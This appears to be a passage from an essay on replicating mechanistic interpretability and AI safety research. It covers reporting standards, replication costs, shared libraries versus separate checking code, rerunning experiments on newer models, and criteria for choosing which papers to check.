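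Biologists agreed on a minimum of this kind for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) cite that standard as a precedent and want interpretability researchers to develop their own. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of one network's behaviour. A third study found both partly correct, but the first two studies' methods had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want the rules to stay minimal and open to revision, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. That warning applies to the table too, since a paper could release every item and still have a misplaced hook, although somebody else could then find the mistake.

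### Cost, shared libraries and newer models

Replicating a study this way may take less time than researchers expect. In a complaint on the forum LessWrong, *zroe1's Shortform*, zroe1 estimated that a junior researcher could check a paper in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team costing about $200,000 a year could cover most of the important ones. The complaint came after zroe1 found a well-received AI safety paper to be "mostly false" outside a very specific evaluation setup. One commenter offered to give probably at least $100,000 to an organisation that checked papers like this. Second Look Research grew out of the complaint.

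The complaint is weak evidence about the field, because zroe1 didn't name the paper, so nobody else could check the verdict. The later *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* is much more cautious. It says that plainly wrong influential papers are rare, and that most replications should be expected to find at most a couple of very minor issues. The time estimate also looks low for a full rebuild, since Breznau and colleagues gave their teams three weeks. Computing costs vary even more. They are close to nothing for GPT-2 small but can reach thousands of dollars for the more ambitious replications the group has in mind.

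The larger problem is that few people have a reason to spend the hours. Researchers gain more from a new result than from checking an old one, and a successful replication rarely makes a publishable paper. The group therefore prefers paid fellowships to bounties. Commenters on *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* questioned whether this is needed, arguing that important findings attract scrutiny anyway and that AI companies presumably test a technique before adopting it. The reply was that private checks don't help anyone outside the company, and that scrutiny tends to come after other researchers have built on the result.

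Anthropic asked for a public review of its 2026 paper on a "global workspace" in Claude, a set of internal representations that the model uses as working memory. The result was *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. The accompanying commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues include Neel Nanda's independent replication of some findings on an open-weight model. This replication is valuable, but it is an extension to a different model, so it can't reveal an error in the code that Anthropic ran on Claude.

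For original research, one well-tested library is probably safer than many private programs, because thousands of users will find bugs that a lone programmer would miss. But if everyone uses the same library, any remaining fault affects every result, and comparing papers cannot reveal it. It is therefore best to do the research in the shared library and check important results in a small separate program, which can be slow and ugly because it has to run only one experiment. Writing a library can also lead to replications. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders reimplemented earlier circuit experiments largely because they were building one.

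The hardest objection to answer is that old findings matter less than whether they hold on current models. Second Look Research partly agrees. It reports that many of its most interesting results came from newer or more capable models, and it has proposed rerunning selected safety experiments at each major model release, for up to about $5,000 per paper. However, it plans to concentrate on papers it has already rebuilt, because the code for other papers is often incomplete or uses settings that differ from those in the paper.

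That order makes sense because a faulty program remains faulty on a new model. Huang's misplaced hook also selected the wrong heads in DistilGPT2, and running it on more models would have produced more wrong lists. A null result on a new model is also hard to interpret if nobody has checked the program on the old one. *Emergent Introspection Does Not Replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports such a null result for Lindsey's finding that Claude can sometimes detect concepts that researchers insert into its activations. If the experiment worked properly, it counts against the idea that every large, fully trained model has this ability, but not against the result for Claude. The negative result for open models also depends on the measure, since other researchers found signs of the ability in two of them when they looked at shifts in the logits instead of the models' written answers.

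### Choosing what to replicate

Most findings need only a quick check, which consists of re-running the code, comparing the untouched model with a reference, running the no-op and single-head tests, confirming that the whole batch changes, and trying about 20 matched control sets. This might take an afternoon for a small model. It would have caught the misplaced hook and the silent change in transformers. Patching between two long prompts at a position before they first differ would have exposed the leak in Zamba2.

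The ROME fault would probably have gone undetected, because it barely affected the average scores for single edits. The full protocol is worth the effort when many later papers build on a result, or when a company or regulator might rely on it to judge whether a model is safe. A narrower rebuild is enough when most of the risk lies in one part of the implementation, such as the weights file for a 4-bit model. Short lists of top components need more checking than broad claims about layers.

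Second Look Research's founding criteria for choosing papers are similar: influence on how people think about AI safety, how much other research depends on the paper, apparent vulnerability, difficulty and recency. Choosing papers that seem vulnerable is a sensible way to find errors, but the resulting failure rate can't be used to estimate the rate for the field. Picking even a fifth of the papers at random would provide a small unbiased sample for that estimate.
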